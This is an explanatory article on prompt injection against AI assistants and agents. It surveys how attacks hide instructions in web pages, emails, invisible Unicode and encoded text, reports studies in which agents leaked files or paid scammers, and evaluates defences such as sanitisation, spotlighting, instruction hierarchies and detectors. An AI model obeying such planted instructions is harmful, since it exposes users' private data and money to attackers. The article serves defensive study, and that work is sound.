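# Prompt injection defences and limits on retrieval in AI systems

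## What is prompt injection, and where can a defence act?

Prompt injection is a security weakness in software that uses large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It happens when a model follows instructions in text that comes from an untrusted party or that the developers meant the model to treat as data. For example, if a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the page contains a line telling any AI system that reads it to do something else, the assistant may well follow that instruction. With a plain chatbot, the harm is usually limited to a strange answer. But many assistants now read email, open files and send messages for their users, and in those systems the same failure can disclose private records to a stranger.

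Nobody has found a complete defence against prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that there may never be one, and that designers should try to make attacks less likely and less damaging. This advice follows from how a language model processes text.

### One sequence of tokens

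A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's request, the earlier conversation and any documents the software has fetched all go into this sequence, with no separate channel for instructions.

Developers wrap each part of the input in role tags, special markers that show whether the text came from the developer, the user or a tool such as a web search. The model is supposed to give the system prompt priority over the user, and to use a fetched web page as information without following instructions in it. In most software, a program enforces a ranking like this and the data cannot override it, but a language model receives the tags as more tokens in the same sequence. As David C puts it, inside the model there is only ever the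 "next token". Whether the model respects the tags therefore depends on its training.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much role tags affect the way a model represents text. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the words stayed the same, the probe could learn only the trace that the tag leaves. They then applied the probe to 200 real conversations in which they had relabelled the users' words as tool output. Across four models, it gave "user" a probability of 76 to 88 per cent and "tool" never more than 20, so the models still represented text that sounded like a user's as user text, despite the tool label.

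The same measurement predicts which attacks work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that acts through tools) give up a private file, Ye and colleagues found that 2 per cent succeeded where the planted command registered least as user text, and 70 per cent where it registered most. They conclude that current models resist attacks largely because they have memorised familiar ones, which would explain why new phrasings keep getting through. They probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may separate the roles better. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that labels alone can enforce a security boundary.

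### How the attack moved from the keyboard to the web page

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts that goes back to September 2022, records how the attack got its name. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a sentence, obeyed an order inside the sentence instead. The next day Willison proposed calling this prompt injection, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. (The phrase had already turned up in a tweet that May.)

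In those examples the attacker was the user, and the harm was mostly embarrassment to the developer. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Not what you've signed up for* that once a system fetches documents, an attacker can plant text where the system is likely to retrieve it, without ever using the system directly. They named this indirect prompt injection and described several delivery routes: a public page that a search will find, an email that an assistant will open, and a snippet that a user will copy and paste without reading it closely.

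To test the idea, they built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models that could search, read the user's open page, fetch web addresses, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes between sessions. All of these tools returned prepared content, so nothing touched a real system. In one test, text planted in an incoming email made the assistant look up the user's contacts and forward the text to them, spreading it like a computer worm. In another, the assistant saved part of the injected text in its notes, and after a reset the injection took effect again as soon as the user asked the assistant to read its notes.

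Greshake and colleagues also tested a live product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, by hiding instructions in pages that it read through a browser sidebar. Microsoft's defence covered only the chat box, so Bing Chat would end a session when a user typed a known injection prompt there but followed similar text in a page.

The paper demonstrates that these attacks were possible in early 2023, but it gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often they would work. Even then, injections aimed at a code-completion tool lost much of their effect inside larger programs. The paper's lasting contribution is its description of the attack route, from planted text through retrieval to a tool call and then to data leaving the system.

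### Injection, jailbreaking and honest mistakes

In direct prompt injection, the user writes a message that overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the injected instructions are in material that the system retrieves or receives, such as a web page, a file or an email. The victim of a direct injection is usually the developer, whereas the victim of an indirect injection is usually the user, who may never see the injected text.

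Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce what its safety training forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. Writers disagree about how it relates to prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. Willison separates the two, arguing that an attack is prompt injection only if it relies on trusted and untrusted text being joined together. He concedes that they overlap, since injected text can also jailbreak a model, and jailbreaking techniques can break defences against injection.

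Willison's distinction is more useful for choosing a defence. Safety training does not forbid a request to forward last month's sales figures to an outside address, and the request would be legitimate if it came from the mailbox's owner. A detector (a separate model that classifies text as safe or as an attack) trained only on jailbreaks may therefore classify the request as safe even when an attacker has injected it.

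A mistaken instruction is one given without hostile intent that is wrong, out of date, misconfigured or misread. Willison documents a borderline case in which a developer gave a chatbot the documentation for one of Willison's programs, asked it about the meaning of life, and got an answer in the character of a gerbil. The search had retrieved a sample command from the release notes that asked a model to play a witty gerbil, and the chatbot followed it. By mechanism this is indirect prompt injection, since the model treated data as an instruction, but there was no attacker. Most mistaken instructions involve no confusion about roles. If an administrator types the wrong forwarding address into a system prompt, the model will correctly obey an instruction from someone entitled to give it, and the message will still go to the wrong person.

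### One request, step by step

In an invented example, a housing charity runs an assistant that answers tenants' questions. It can search the web and the charity's case files, and it can send email. The files hold names, incomes and medical details, and in some cases the new address of someone who has left a violent partner. A tenant asks whether her landlord can keep her deposit to pay for repainting. One of the pages the assistant finds is a thread on a renters' forum, where somebody has posted an instruction to forward the tenant's case file to an outside email address.

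*My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together make a system vulnerable to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The charity's assistant meets all three, each for a sensible reason.

When the tenant's query arrives, the software knows who she is, so ordinary program code can decide which case files this session may open before any model runs. If the code allows only hers, a later injection cannot reach anyone else's. Screening her message for direct injection would find nothing, because she is asking an honest question.

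**Retrieval.** The system turns her question into searches and retrieves several web pages and her file. Its retrieval scope is the set of sources it may use for a request, and the charity can narrow it. An allowlist permits only the websites on it, while a blocklist permits all websites except those on it. A metadata filter selects documents by recorded labels such as jurisdiction or date. If the forum falls outside the scope, its text never reaches the model. Scope matters even more because many systems search by similarity of meaning. Such a search always returns its closest matches, however poor, as Willison explained in the gerbil case, whereas a keyword search can return nothing.

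**Assembly of the prompt.** The software joins the system prompt, the question and the retrieved passages into one sequence of tokens. Just before this, input sanitisation can use fixed rules to remove or rewrite parts of the text, for instance by deleting words that a human visitor to the page could not see. A prompt-level filter can also act here, either by screening each passage with a detector or by marking the text to show the model which parts are data. If the forum post gets through these defences, it sits in the same sequence as the charity's own instructions.

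**The model's output.** Developers train models to put genuine instructions ahead of text in the data that looks like an instruction. If this works, the tenant just gets an answer about repainting. If the injection succeeds, the output also contains a request to call the email tool, with her case file as the message. The output is only text, so no email is sent until a program acts on that request.

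The charity can also enforce rules at the tool call, where the model's output cannot change them. Sanitisation, filters and training all make a model less likely to obey the forum post. A rule in the email program that refuses unknown recipients, or holds each message until a caseworker approves it, applies even if the model obeys. David C wants designers to put more of their effort into safeguards of this kind. He also passes on a principle from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's. This would severely restrict the charity's assistant. An anonymous forum poster has no right to open case files, so an assistant that had read the forum could not open them either, although a good answer about the deposit may need both.

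Logging helps at the same point, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right, and a run of failed tool calls may reveal the attack before it succeeds.

**Data leaving.** If the email program accepts the request to send the file, the last defence is a check on outgoing data, covering the recipient, the message's contents and the servers the system may contact. Removing the email tool would block only the most obvious route for exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it. Greshake and colleagues noted that operations that look like reading can also send information out, because a search query or a request for a web address can include private details that end up on a server the attacker controls.

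### How researchers score a defence

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The choice between counting attempts and counting test cases can change the figure greatly. Suppose a researcher tries ten wordings on each of 50 tasks, and exactly one wording works on each task. The rate is 10 per cent by attempt but 100 per cent by test case, because every task had one successful attack.

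An attacker with a low success rate can also succeed by trying many times. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures should do better. This is why Willison says that 99 per cent is a failing grade in application security.

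A success rate also depends on the attack as much as on the defence, so testing only one kind of attack can make a vulnerable model look safe. Ye and colleagues gave agents a web page to summarise and a secret file to protect. Ordinary planted commands extracted the file in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts on every model except one, where they succeeded in 26 per cent. On the same task, a different class of injected text succeeded in 56 to 70 per cent of attempts across all the models.

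Prompt injection attacks can be static or adaptive. A static attack is a fixed text that testers can run against many systems to compare the results. In an adaptive attack, the attacker sees how the defence responds and revises the text until it gets through. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, but someone who wants the charity's files will adapt, and defences with excellent scores on static tests have often failed against adaptive attacks.

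Blocking everything would bring the attack success rate to zero, so that rate means little without a count of false positives, the harmless pieces of text that a defence blocks or flags. If the charity's assistant reads 10,000 pages a month, ten of which carry injections, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless pages will block about 100 of them and catch at most ten injections. Housing advice is hard for such a detector because good advice pages consist largely of instructions, such as "write to the landlord" or "send a copy of the tenancy agreement to the deposit scheme".

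## What does cleaning the input remove?

Input sanitisation removes text based on its form. A program can reliably delete all HTML comments from a page, but no rule can identify every instruction, because whether a sentence is an instruction depends on its meaning. Sanitisation therefore works best against text that is hidden from human visitors.

### From length limits to stock phrases

Length and format limits usually come first. The program refuses file types it doesn't need and cuts each document at a set number of characters, which removes any injection after that point. But an injection may be only one sentence long, and it is often near the top. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 53 per cent of the injected instructions found in a search of 1.2 billion web addresses were in the headers that a server sends before a page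 or in the first part of the page's code. A length limit could let those through and still cut the last chapters of a long tenancy guide.

The next operation is Unicode normalisation. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes several versions of many letters, and normalisation converts them to one. Later rules can then match words written in full-width or decorative letters. Normalisation does not convert lookalikes from other alphabets, because a Cyrillic "а" is a different letter from a Latin "a". Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement that used this swap. Normalisation can also damage numbers. NFKC, a widely used form, turns "2½ weeks' rent" into "21⁄2 weeks' rent".

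A separate rule deletes invisible characters and characters that reverse the direction of text. An attacker can write whole sentences in invisible characters. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) describes how Rehberger, a security researcher, used one block of them to pass hidden instructions to Microsoft Copilot. The rule reliably deletes every character on the program's list but misses any that aren't, so the list has to be long. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters and found 130 that had no visible effect in a terminal, a text document or a spreadsheet file. But deleting them all would garble some messages from the charity's tenants, because Persian spelling uses one of the invisible characters and text that mixes Arabic or Hebrew with English may need direction marks.

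On web pages, most hidden text sits in the code. A program can delete comments, metadata and server headers completely, since the format marks where each begins and ends. Text inside ordinary page elements is harder to remove, because the styling determines whether a visitor sees it. The simplest rule deletes elements whose style tells the browser not to show them, but only 281 of the 2,703 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found concealed in page elements used that method. More often the text matched its background, lay under another element or fell outside the visible window. The program has to load the page in a browser and compute what appears to find these. It also has to wait for scripts to finish, because the script in the scam advertisement assembled its instructions after a delay. Somebody must also decide what counts as hidden. Khodayari and colleagues included any text whose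 contrast with its background was below 4.5 to 1, so a cleaner with the same threshold would delete pale grey text that falls just under that ratio but is still legible.

Stripping out the HTML tags without first deleting the hidden text can be worse than doing nothing. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, each in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9 per cent of runs with the tags stripped, against 1.1 per cent with the full HTML. Part of the gap arises because the HTML was too long for some models, and 20.3 per cent of the full-HTML runs failed. But snapshots of the page as a browser renders it also gave 1.1 per cent, with few failures. Stripping the tags probably raises the rate because it keeps the hidden text but removes the signs that it was hidden.

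Removing active links and images leaves the model with no ready-made web address to open or copy into its answer. The text around a link stays, including any request to visit a site, and the tenant loses the link to the form she needs. Images are harder to clean because text rules cannot examine pixels. The scam advertisement included some of its instructions as a picture, which text-recognition software could read. A program can discard images, or convert them to text and clean the result, but neither helps if the model takes in the image directly. Likewise, rules can clean a transcript of audio but not the recording itself.

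Attackers also encode text, for example in Base64, which rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Decoding exposes the hidden text but doesn't remove it, so the other rules have to run again on the result. The scam advertisement had encoded some text twice, so decoding it once would have left that text still encoded. No program can try every possible encoding, and automatic decoding can break code samples and web addresses that use an encoding for ordinary reasons.

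Pattern matching comes last, and deletes or blocks stock phrases such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. It always catches exact matches, but David C warns against relying on it because an attacker can rephrase in infinitely many ways. It also flags harmless text. When Google searched an archive of the public web for popular injection phrases, most of the matches were harmless, many of them in research papers and articles about prompt injection. Unit 42's report opens with a request that AI agents treat its examples as educational and not follow them. A rule that deleted text addressed to AI agents would remove that warning and could leave the examples in place.

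In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) tested two of these operations. They planted instructions in five places on pages resembling social media posts, had open models answer questions from the pages, and measured the share of questions on which the model followed a planted instruction. Their Unicode normalisation also deleted invisible characters.

| Hiding place | No cleaning | HTML cleaning | Unicode normalisation |
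|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% |
| Off-screen text | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% |
| Descriptions of images | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% |
| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% |

Each operation works almost entirely on its own hiding places, so a system that runs only one is exposed to instructions hidden elsewhere. With both operations and a prompt rule that every sentence must cite its source, the average fell to 4.7 per cent, and instructions in the visible body text made up 49 per cent of the remaining failures. Together, the two cleaning operations reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the pattern across hiding places probably carries over to larger models better than the rates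 do.

### A harmless page before and after

Suppose the charity's assistant retrieves a council's advice page, invented here, and the program applies all of these operations at their strictest.

| Part of the page | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Repainting and your deposit | Repainting and your deposit |
| Metadata | Updated 3 March 2026; applies to England | (nothing) |
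| Editor's comment in the code | Legal team to check in April | (nothing) |
| First sentence | Your landlord cannot keep 2½ weeks' rent for ordinary wear. | Your landlord cannot keep 21⁄2 weeks' rent for ordinary wear. |
| Second sentence | Ignore previous versions of this guidance. | (nothing) |
| Panel that opens on a click | If your landlord never protected the deposit, you may have a claim. | (nothing) |
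| Description of an image | Flow chart: landlord, deposit scheme, court | (nothing) |
| Link | Start a dispute, with the form's address | Start a dispute |

Of the items removed, only the editor's comment was of no use to the tenant. The panel may have contained the most useful sentence on the page, but a rule applied to the page before anyone has clicked on it cannot distinguish the panel from an injection. The metadata is also useful because it allows filtering by date or jurisdiction. Before cleaning, the charity could copy the date and country into separate fields and open the panels, though opening them would also make any injection inside them visible.

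### What people have planted on real websites

Two collections from 2026 give an idea of how much of this text a rule could catch. They come from Forcepoint and Zscaler, which sell protection against such text and so have a reason to make the threat look large.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written by Sewani for Forcepoint, describes ten injections, including attempts to obtain secret keys, a $5,000 payment and a poem about corn. Four were in HTML comments, one was in a metadata tag and two were in elements set not to display, so the simplest deletions would remove seven. Two more relied on other styling. One of these used a class that web designers normally apply to text for screen readers, so a rule against it would also delete help for blind visitors. Rules could therefore remove all but the tenth, a command to delete files, which was in plain view. Sewani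 treats all ten as attacks but offers no evidence that any worked, and the one requesting a poem reads more like a site owner's refusal to let AI systems use the site's writing.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns. The first used fake software documentation, with off-screen text and structured metadata that told coding agents to buy a three-dollar licence. Zscaler tested 26 models in a sandbox, with a payment tool and no spending limit, and 4 paid. A cleaner could delete the off-screen text and metadata, but the visible page would still show the same payment options, because the scam also targets human developers. The second campaign imitated a cryptocurrency site and used hidden text that called it the authoritative address. Two of the 26 models accepted this claim, each in a different set-up, and none did when Zscaler supplied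 the genuine site for comparison. Zscaler did not report how the models behaved on cleaned copies of the pages.

Two of Unit 42's first ten cases are in visible text, both in page footers. The Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler collections overlap, so their counts can't be added together. The site with the $5,000 request appears in both Forcepoint's and Unit 42's collections, and one of Unit 42's shopping scams belongs to the group of sites that Zscaler traced.

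Khodayari and colleagues, who were not selling a product, did a much larger survey. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 98 per cent of those whose visibility they could check were hidden, by their definition. Most had less dramatic aims than those in the company reports. More than half were meant to make an AI system produce garbage, several thousand were instructions not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and only 13 were requests for secrets. Google likewise found mostly pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away, although malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

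On these figures, deleting hidden text would remove nearly all the injections researchers have found so far. But Khodayari and colleagues, Google and Forcepoint all began their searches with familiar phrases, so they were bound to miss a newly worded injection that blends into the visible page. For the same reason, the finding by Khodayari and colleagues that 54 templates account for 95 per cent of cases is weak evidence that pattern matching works. An attacker who learns that a system deletes hidden text can also put the instruction in the main text, as the forum poster in the charity example did.

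### Why databases have a cure and prompts do not

Databases once had a similar problem with visible text. Suppose the charity's software looks up a tenant by pasting her surname between quotation marks into a command in SQL, the language of most databases. If her name is O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the name early and the database treats "Brien" as part of the command. In an attack called SQL injection, an attacker types SQL after the apostrophe and may be able to read or change the entire database.

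A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by sending the command with an empty slot and supplying the surname separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it fills the slot, so whatever goes in can only be a value. David C's comparison of the two kinds of injection centres on this guarantee. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults have since made them rare.

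SQL has a small formal grammar, so a database can determine what a command will do without reading the data supplied to it, such as a surname. A language model cannot do this because a prompt has no separate slot for data. The user's question and any retrieved text, such as a forum post, reach the model as one sequence of tokens. A program also cannot neutralise dangerous characters in a prompt, as it can with an apostrophe in SQL, because an instruction in ordinary language needs no special characters.

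### Reducing text to a fixed type

A stronger form of cleaning keeps free text away from the model. Ordinary code accepts a date, a number or a choice from a menu and rejects everything else. For a deposit dispute, the charity might need the date the tenancy began, the sum withheld and one of eight reasons. A choice among eight carries as much information as three yes-or-no answers, and a date within a ten-year span carries about as much as twelve. That is too little to spell out an instruction to forward a file. An attacker can still supply a false date or the wrong reason, and the program will act on it.

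A model can reduce the input, for instance by reading a landlord's letter and returning only the sum. An injection in the letter may take over that model, but the code will still reject any output that isn't a number in the permitted range. This guarantee is lost if any field accepts free text, such as a box for "other details". The letter itself must also never reach the model that can open files or send email.

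This treatment can work for booking appointments, filling in forms, sorting mail into folders and reading totals from invoices. It can also work, with some drawbacks, for David C's example of software that scores job applications, where a candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV. If the scoring program received only years of experience and qualifications from a fixed list, the hidden instruction could not reach it. The candidate could still lie about the years, as on any CV, and an honest candidate with an unusual career might fit none of the categories.

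Cleaning the input does not work for summaries, translations and advice, because they depend on the wording of the source. For example, a tenant who asks about repainting needs an answer drawn from pages of prose.

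## How do prompt-level filters tell instructions from data?

Prompt-level filters handle text that must reach the model in its original wording. They either mark the text as data or screen it with a detector.

### Delimiters and spotlighting

The simplest way to mark a retrieved page as data is with delimiters. The software puts one symbol before the page and another after it, and the system prompt tells the model never to obey anything between them. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested delimiters and two stronger methods on OpenAI's 2023 models. In datamarking, the software replaces every space in the page with an unusual character, so the mark runs throughout the text. In encoding, it converts the page to a code such as Base64, and the system prompt tells the model to decode the page and work on it without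 obeying any instructions it contains.

Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each with an instruction to drop the task and reply with one keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, it followed the instruction in about 60 per cent of them, and a warning in the system prompt barely changed that rate. Delimiters halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1 per cent, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did no measurable harm to performance on four standard language tests, but GPT-3.5-Turbo made so many mistakes decoding text that the researchers recommend encoding only for stronger models.

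Delimiters work only against an attacker who doesn't know them, because anyone who does can write the closing symbol and put instructions after it. Datamarking can still work after the system prompt leaks if the software picks a new random mark for each request. Five characters drawn from a set of 30 give 30^5, or about 24 million, possible marks. Encoding can be safe even if the attacker knows the code, provided that nobody can write text that becomes a readable instruction once encoded. ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places, fails this condition because applying it twice restores the original text.

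Hines and colleagues could not explain why spotlighting helps. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) examines a version that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. The paper attributes the benefit mainly to the markers breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger the model. If that is right, the markers help more by garbling the attack than by showing the model where text came from. According to the paper, the defence will probably work poorly in some languages.

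Newer tests on agents are less encouraging. In *AutoDojo* (2026), static attacks succeeded about as often with spotlighting as without it. With spotlighting, the attack success rate on everyday tasks fell from 80 to 72 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and rose from 82.5 to 88 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Repeating the task and ranking the sources

Task repetition repeats the user's request in the prompt after the retrieved text. *AgentArmor* (2025) describes its use in agents, where the software repeats the request after every tool call. The method assumes that an injection works by distracting the model from its task, and that the attacker cannot add anything after the repeated request.

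Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, tested repetition and delimiters on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging program Slack. Repetition cut the attack success rate from 54.5 to 29.9 per cent, while delimiters cut it only to 51.5 per cent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that static attacks on the same benchmark succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against spotlighting and repetition, but both defences failed against adaptive attacks. Differences in the models and attacks may explain why the two papers' results differ.

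Stated priority levels go further by having the model follow the system prompt over the user, and the user over tool results. Developers can state this order in the prompt, and they also train it in by showing the model conflicts and rewarding it for following the higher source. The first such training, in 2024, used three levels on GPT-3.5. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes a similar chain of command, and that recent evaluations of commercial models found the ranking brittle.

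A ranking depends on the quality of its labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training a model to trust a privileged label also helps an attacker who can forge it, because the model gives more weight to whatever text carries the label. The labels are also too coarse to separate the charity's own case file from an anonymous forum post. Both reach the model as tool results, although the charity trusts the case file far more. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises fixed role labels for allowing so few levels. More levels may not help by themselves. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared training on five levels with training on three and found a trade-off between generality and specialisation.

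Some developers train the model to disregard instructions in tool results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts one such model, MetaSecAlign, among the strongest defences against static attacks. But Shi and colleagues left its predecessor, SecAlign, out of their comparison because it did poorly on AgentDojo's tasks even without an attack.

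### Classifiers, judges and known-task tests

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) found that his pattern-matching rules caught about 92 per cent of injections that openly override earlier instructions, but only 35 to 45 per cent of subtler indirect ones.

**A small fine-tuned classifier** is a language model that developers train on texts labelled as harmless or injected. It gives each text a score between 0 and 1. The software scores every tool result before the agent reads it and blocks any result above a chosen threshold. This approach relies on the attacker writing something similar to the training examples.

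**A general model used as a judge** needs no special training. PromptArmor uses a model such as GPT-4.1 to check whether a tool result contains an injection. If the model finds one, it outputs the injected text, and ordinary code deletes that text from the result, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation. The agent can then continue with the rest.

The judge has to read the attacker's text too, so the method assumes that the text won't take over the judge. This assumption held up surprisingly well against static attacks. Attacks on undefended agents running GPT-4.1 succeeded more than half the time, but the same model missed only 0.13 per cent of injected results when used as the judge. Weaker judges did much worse. GPT-3.5 missed 60 per cent, which fell to 16 per cent after Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small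 model, flagged 63 per cent of harmless results, and with step-by-step reasoning switched on, it missed 76 per cent of injected ones.

**A known-task test** detects injected instructions by checking whether retrieved text diverts a model from a task with a known answer. The software tells a separate model to repeat a random secret key and ignore the text that follows, then adds the retrieved text. If the key is missing from the output, the text has probably diverted the model, so the software blocks the text. The key must stay secret from the attacker, even if the attacker knows how the test works.

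*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) deliberately makes the separate test model easier to divert than a normal one. Training alternates between searching for injected text that misleads the agent's model but leaves the key in the test model's output, and retraining the test model to omit the key when given those texts and keep it when given clean ones. On seven language tasks, such as summarising and spam detection, the detector flagged almost no clean text and missed at most 7 per cent of injected samples from nine existing attacks. It is weaker when the attacker's task is the same as the user's. For instance, a spammer who wants a spam filter to pass a post may only need to change the post's wording, which leaves no instruction to divert the test model.

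Shi and colleagues compared most of these methods on 629 AgentDojo cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1. They counted an attack as successful if any of four fixed wordings achieved the attacker's goal.

| Defence | Harmless results flagged | Injected results missed | Attack success rate | User's tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
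| None | n/a | n/a | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| Delimiters | n/a | n/a | 51.5% | 67.5% |
| Task repetition | n/a | n/a | 29.9% | 76.4% |
| Small classifier (ProtectAI) | 28.4% | 22.0% | 18.9% | 29.7% |
| Known-task test (DataSentinel) | 0.1% | 48.8% | 38.6% | 46.4% |
| Judge (GPT-3.5) | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| Judge (GPT-4.1) | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 72.0% |

The classifier stopped many attacks, but agents using it completed fewer than a third of their tasks. DataSentinel missed almost half of the injected results, far more than in its designers' own tests. The GPT-4.1 judge looks excellent, but Shi and colleagues designed the method and chose its prompt. They checked whether GPT-4.1 had memorised the benchmark and found little sign of it.

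### Why a high score may not carry over

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026; not the lead author of *DataSentinel*) measured how well a detector's score on one benchmark predicts its score on another. He replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and τ-bench, a customer service simulation, with no attacker present, so he knew every result was harmless. Then he planted static attacks and replayed the calls. For each of 15 detectors, he set the threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of harmless results, then counted the injections it caught.

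PIGuard, a 2025 classifier, caught 95.1 per cent of injections on BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1 per cent on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. The data also included most of the attack wordings that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard did no better on these familiar wordings, catching 52.1 per cent of the tool results that contained them and 55.8 per cent of those with new wordings. Horizon-Labs, a 2026 classifier trained on agent-style inputs, caught 82.2 per cent on AgentDojo and 100 per cent on τ-bench. Liu found no overlap between the agent benchmarks and the training data he could check. A classifier seems to learn what an injection looks like in a particular kind of document, and much less about injections in general.

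False positive rates varied less between the two agent benchmarks. At its default setting, PIGuard flagged 29.5 per cent of harmless AgentDojo results, including a message confirming a password update. Since one flagged result can stop a whole task, PIGuard would have blocked 59.8 per cent of tasks. Both benchmarks are simulations, and the rates on real web pages will differ.

### Why most alarms are false

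Even a very good detector raises mostly false alarms when injections are rare. Suppose a system reads 100,000 passages a day, 10 of which carry injections. A detector that catches 95 per cent of injections and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other passages would flag about 1,000 harmless passages a day and at most 10 injections.

- Injections caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 a day
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01 = about 1,000 a day
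- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ 1,009.4 = 0.94 per cent
- Injections missed: 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 a day, or one every two days on average

At one minute per alarm, staff would need about 17 hours to check a day's alarms. If the software dropped the flagged passages instead, users would lose 1,000 harmless passages a day, and some of their questions would go unanswered. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless passage in 10,500.

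The example overstates how accurate detectors are, since none of Liu's 15 caught 95 per cent of AgentDojo's injections at that false positive rate. It may also overstate how common injections are. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed them on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages in the Common Crawl archive, or about one page in 124,000. At that rate, 100,000 random pages would contain fewer than one injection on average, and the same detector would raise some 1,300 false alarms for each injection it caught. Their search missed injections with unfamiliar wording, though, and an attacker with a particular target won't choose pages at random.

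With GPT-4o as its judge, PromptArmor flagged 0.07 per cent of harmless results. In a system that handles 100,000 harmless results a day, that would still mean about 70 false alarms against 10 real injections caught. Most tests are also too small to show whether a filter's false-alarm rate is low enough for a busy system. Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's 339 harmless results, but by the statistical rule of three, its true rate could still be nearly 0.9 per cent. It flagged 0.7 per cent of the 1,533 harmless results in τ-bench.

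Developers can raise the threshold to get fewer alarms, but the filter will then miss more injections. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which describes Meta's Prompt Guard 2 classifiers, compares detectors at the threshold where false positives reduce an agent's usefulness by 3 per cent. This makes the loss of usefulness explicit, but a charity and a bank might not accept the same loss.

### The same sentence can be proper or not

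Some false alarms come from text that contains harmless instructions. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that its combined defences flagged 5.7 per cent of harmless retrievals, mostly passages with instruction-like language, such as technical documentation. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grammar tool that tells a writing assistant to use the active voice.

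Training cannot make a detector that sees only the passage reliably tell instructions from data, because the answer can depend on what the user asked for. Suppose a deposit scheme sends tenants a letter requesting a copy of their tenancy agreement. One tenant tells a charity's AI assistant to send whatever the scheme requests in the letter, while another only wants the letter translated. Sending the agreement is right for the first tenant and wrong for the second, but the detector receives identical text and must give both the same score, so it will be wrong for one of them.

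He et al. argue more broadly that markings, classifiers, known-task tests and most trained defences all depend on whether text looks or behaves like an injection, and the attacker controls the text. They propose checking whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot change. Their method, RETA, trains the agent's own model to reason through this question after every tool result.

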